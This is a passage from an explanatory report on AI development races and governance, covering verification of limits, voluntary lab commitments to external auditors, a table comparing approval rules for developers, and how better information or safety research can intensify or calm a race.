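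Rendall and colleagues also warn that states may refuse the monitoring needed to verify limits on AI development. In the long run, better algorithms may let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They think joint safety research might succeed even if limits fail, because no state wants a rival to lose control of its AI. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union technology that prevents unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

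### Outside audits

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House that each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor to examine its safety work, and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. Stan (2026) also reports, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that minimum internal standards are due by January 31. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

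Audits could weaken the curse if a developer may proceed only when its auditor agrees. Suppose that auditors are as accurate as developers, make independent mistakes and apply the same 25% limit. The table compares audits with other rules for five developers, when the true risk makes building harmful (35%) and when it makes building worthwhile (15%):

| Rule | Chance that someone builds at 35% risk | Chance that someone builds at 15% risk |
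|---|---|---|
| Each developer follows its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| Each asks five auditors and needs one to approve | 38% | Over 99% |
| Each lowers its limit from 25% to 17% | 17% | 99% |
| Each needs the approval of its own auditor | 12% | Over 99% |
| All need the approval of the same auditor | 9% | 84% |
| A majority of the developers must approve | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |

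Giving each company a separate auditor removes most of the danger in this example and blocks almost no worthwhile projects. Much of the benefit disappears if companies can choose a lenient auditor, which is a risk whenever they hire their own. The risk would be greater if the auditor also profited from approval. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

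The results for voting match those of Bostrom and colleagues, who find that a majority vote comes close to the best possible outcome. But a vote among developers leaves out everyone who decided that the technology was too dangerous to develop, who are the people most likely to vote against it. A vote also fails if one developer intends to go ahead whatever the result. A developer can lower its own limit without communicating with the others, but if it does so alone, it may only give way to those who do not.

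### When better information makes a race worse

Better information about the danger usually weakens the curse. If research cut the typical error in the example from 10 points to 5, the chance that at least one of five developers would go ahead when the true risk was 35% would fall from 58% to 11%.

Research that makes fast work safer can increase the overall chance of disaster. In the two-developer race, both can stay careful when fast work carries a 15% risk. If new research reduces that risk to 8%, going fast against a careful rival has an expected payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for staying careful, so both speed up. The chance of disaster then rises from zero to 8%, and each developer's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.14. Safety research therefore does more good if it removes nearly all of the danger, or if a rule against fast work is already in place.

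As in the race models, information about rivals' capabilities can also either reduce or increase risk. Publishing exact measures of each company's progress could intensify a close race, and a developer that learned it had overrated its own position might take fewer precautions.

News that a rival is being careful is more likely to help. In the two-developer race, suspicion of a rival alone can make an accurate developer speed up, and a reliable inspection could remove that suspicion. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such news should normally arrive fast. Auditors could help by confirming that a company meets a safety standard without revealing how capable its systems are.

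This will be harder if companies keep their best AI models to themselves, as some insiders told Mills they should. Rivals would then have to guess how capable those AI models were. In theoretical models of a race, such ignorance sometimes makes the race safer. But if rivals also cannot tell whether a company is still training larger AI models in private, they have less reason to believe it has slowed down.
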